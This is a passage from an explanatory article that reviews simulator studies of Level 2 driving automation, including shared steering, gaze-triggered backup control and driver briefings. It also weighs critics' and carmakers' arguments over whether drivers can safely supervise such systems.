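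The displays also had drawbacks. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, which Wang and colleagues attributed to clutter. Drivers who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the system more, by 16 to 21 points (the average rating was 46). This is worrying because the system was failing repeatedly, and on the Volvo test track the drivers who trusted the car most were the ones who crashed.

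Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers are more aware after dark, but their own table shows significantly lower awareness at night, so the claim is not reliable. Boxes alone look like the most promising version because they improved rated awareness without significantly raising trust, though nobody has yet shown that they prevent crashes.

### Steering together

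Most Level 2 systems either steer or let the driver steer. With shared steering (also called haptic shared control), the driver and the motor turn the wheel together all the time. The driver can feel the motor's input, and the system can sense the driver's. This should shorten the reaction delay, since the driver is already steering and can feel a wrong move by the car as a push on the wheel.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements with 24 drivers at Delft University of Technology in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. Their car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road and repeatedly pulled out to overtake slower traffic. In each of eight automated trials, four per arrangement, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though it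 had not detected them. In the switching version, the automation disengaged as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel, and it began to resume control after one second without such force.

With shared steering, drivers reacted 1.3 standard deviations sooner, kept a minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist that was 0.35 standard deviations longer, and needed less force at the wheel. The published comparisons are not in seconds, so they can't be used in the stopping inequality.

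The faster reactions with shared steering are hard to interpret because the researchers timed reactions differently for the two designs. With shared steering, the reaction began when the driver's force opposed the motor's, whereas with switching it began when control passed to the driver. A driver who only holds the wheel still against the motor already produces an opposing force, which might count as a very quick reaction. Time to collision, which doesn't have this problem, also favours shared steering, but by much less.

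The 24 drivers knew that the automation might steer them into a collision, and it steered toward one in every automated trial. George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The experiment doesn't show whether steering also helps when a car fails to brake, because the drivers had no pedals and a car that fails to brake doesn't push on the steering wheel. The Volvo drivers who steered for themselves provide some indirect evidence that it does.

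With shared steering, the driver never gets a rest, which is much of what people pay for. Some participants disliked the motor pushing against them, and one felt less responsible after being forced into certain moves. Participants also tended to trust the shared version more, so it might eventually make drivers complacent too. Drivers reported feeling more in control in trials where they reacted later, so that feeling was a poor guide to their actual control.

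### Automation as the backup

Another option is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in when the person is distracted. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested this with 91 students in a simple desktop simulator, also at Delft. Everyone did a visual memory task on a laptop during a drive of less than three minutes. A fallen tree blocked the road after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation detected neither. At the automated car's speed, drivers had about 5 seconds to respond to the tree and 2 seconds for the motorcycle.

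Some students supervised an automated car, and others drove without automation. The rest drove with automation as a backup, which an eye tracker could trigger. In one version, the automation took over and gradually slowed the car whenever the driver looked away for too long. In another, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Half of the students with a backup saw a message when it was on, and the other half did not know it existed, because drivers who know about a backup might look away more.

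When supervising, students did nothing in 16 of 52 encounters with an obstacle, or 31 percent. With the backup, they failed to notice or did not try to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 encounters. The two figures come from different measures, based partly on steering and brake records and partly on an experimenter's notes, but the gap is large. Students looked away 75 percent of the time when supervising and 54 percent with the backup, which is about as much as in ordinary driving.

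However, the car hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 encounters with the backup, and in none of the 24 without automation. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to malfunctions in their set-up. In another 19, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. The researchers treat these as explainable artefacts too, but these collisions point to a real danger in the design. The automation keeps control until the driver has watched the road for a set time, which should have been 2 seconds but was 4 because of a programming error. Even in 2 seconds, a car at 70 km/h travels 39 metres. A usable backup would have to give up control as soon as the driver firmly turns the wheel or presses the brake.

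Even then, the backup would share a weakness with Level 2. It takes over only when the driver is looking elsewhere, so nobody is watching for its mistakes. But it drives much less than a Level 2 system. The version that also waited for a predicted conflict was in control 17 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the version that responded only to the driver's gaze. Students also preferred the version that waited, because the gaze-only version kept slowing them down for what felt like false alarms. When the system's status was displayed, they rated the version that waited 6.3 out of 10 and the gaze-only version 3.9.

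Hiding the backup made no significant difference to where people looked or how they drove. This is weak support for hiding it, because drivers can hardly learn to rely on it in less than three minutes. A carmaker couldn't keep it secret from buyers anyway. Cabrall and colleagues also say that the backup significantly reduced time off the road compared with ordinary driving, but the difference in their own table is not significant.

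One result in the experiment favoured keeping a hand on the wheel. Ten of the 13 students who supervised with their hands off did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was gone by the second obstacle. The researchers counted any steering activity as a response, so a few of the hands-on responses may have been accidental. That may be why the Volvo experiments, which counted collisions instead, found no benefit.

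### Telling drivers beforehand

Instruction is cheap and needs no new hardware. In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation received one of three briefings of about five minutes. One gave only minimal information, one explained how the system senses the road and controls the car, and one focused on the system's limits. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked hard and the system asked the driver to take over.

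The group that had learned how the system works responded fastest, with a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the group that had learned its limits and 2.7 for the group given a minimal briefing. Only the difference between 2.1 and 2.8 seconds was statistically significant. The fastest group also looked at the dashboard display more. That may have helped them notice the request, but in a silent failure the display shows no request, and drivers who look at it spend less time watching the road.

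The briefings made no difference to trust, which rose in all three groups as the car drove well. People whose trust grew more also reported somewhat more mind-wandering. Learning about the system's limits can even mislead drivers, because someone who hears that it struggles in rain and fog may relax on a clear day.

A longer lesson did not solve the problem either. More than a quarter of the Volvo drivers who were taught for half an hour still hit the obstacle. Instruction can correct a false belief about the system, but it seems much less able to keep a driver ready for a failure after half an hour of trouble-free driving.

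### Should Level 2 exist in this form?

Critics such as Canellas and Haga see these design changes as attempts to improve a job that people should not have been given. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA, has also long argued that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

Canellas and Haga argue that decades of research on monitoring make Level 2 crashes foreseeable, which could make designers liable for them. Under one account of American liability law, a designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew that such accidents were systematically related to a precaution the designer did not take. Canellas and Haga also fear that drivers who rarely drive will lose the skill they need in an emergency, or never acquire it.

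The evidence supports a narrower claim. People can supervise a car for a while, as the Leeds and Utah studies suggest, but they are bad at responding within two or three seconds to a rare, unexpected failure, as the Volvo crashes show. The legal argument also needs a precaution that works. A lower speed clearly qualifies, but going by the experiments above, displays and instruction do not yet.

Canellas and Haga take aviation as their model. In 1989, after several high-profile crashes, a task force of American airlines questioned the assumption that the maximum available automation is always appropriate. Airlines kept their autopilots but changed how pilots work with them, which is a precedent for redesigning automation more than for abolishing it. The precedent is a demanding one, because pilots train for failures and fly in pairs.

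Carmakers reply that the system makes careful drivers safer. After a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla said that attentive drivers who are ready to take control are safer with Autopilot than drivers without assistance. That may well be true, but it compares only the system's attentive users with unassisted drivers. A fair comparison must also include drivers whom the system has made inattentive. Suppose, to use invented rates, that attentive drivers with the system crash half as often as unassisted drivers, and inattentive ones three times as often. The system would then make driving more dangerous overall if its users were inattentive for more than a fifth of their miles.

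Tesla's later comparison by type of road does include them, because it covers everyone who had Full Self-Driving on, attentive or not. Despite the reservations above, the lower collision rates it reports are the best evidence for the makers' side. They are also hard to reconcile with the view that supervising the system is hopeless, unless failures that require the driver to intervene quickly are very rare or AEB prevents most of the resulting collisions.

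Neither side has compared Level 2 cars with cars that have the same cameras, AEB and adaptive cruise control but leave the steering to the driver. This comparison matters most for the design. If Level 2 cars crash less often on the same roads, automated steering is worth the driver's loss of involvement; otherwise, drivers have taken on the job of supervising it only for comfort.
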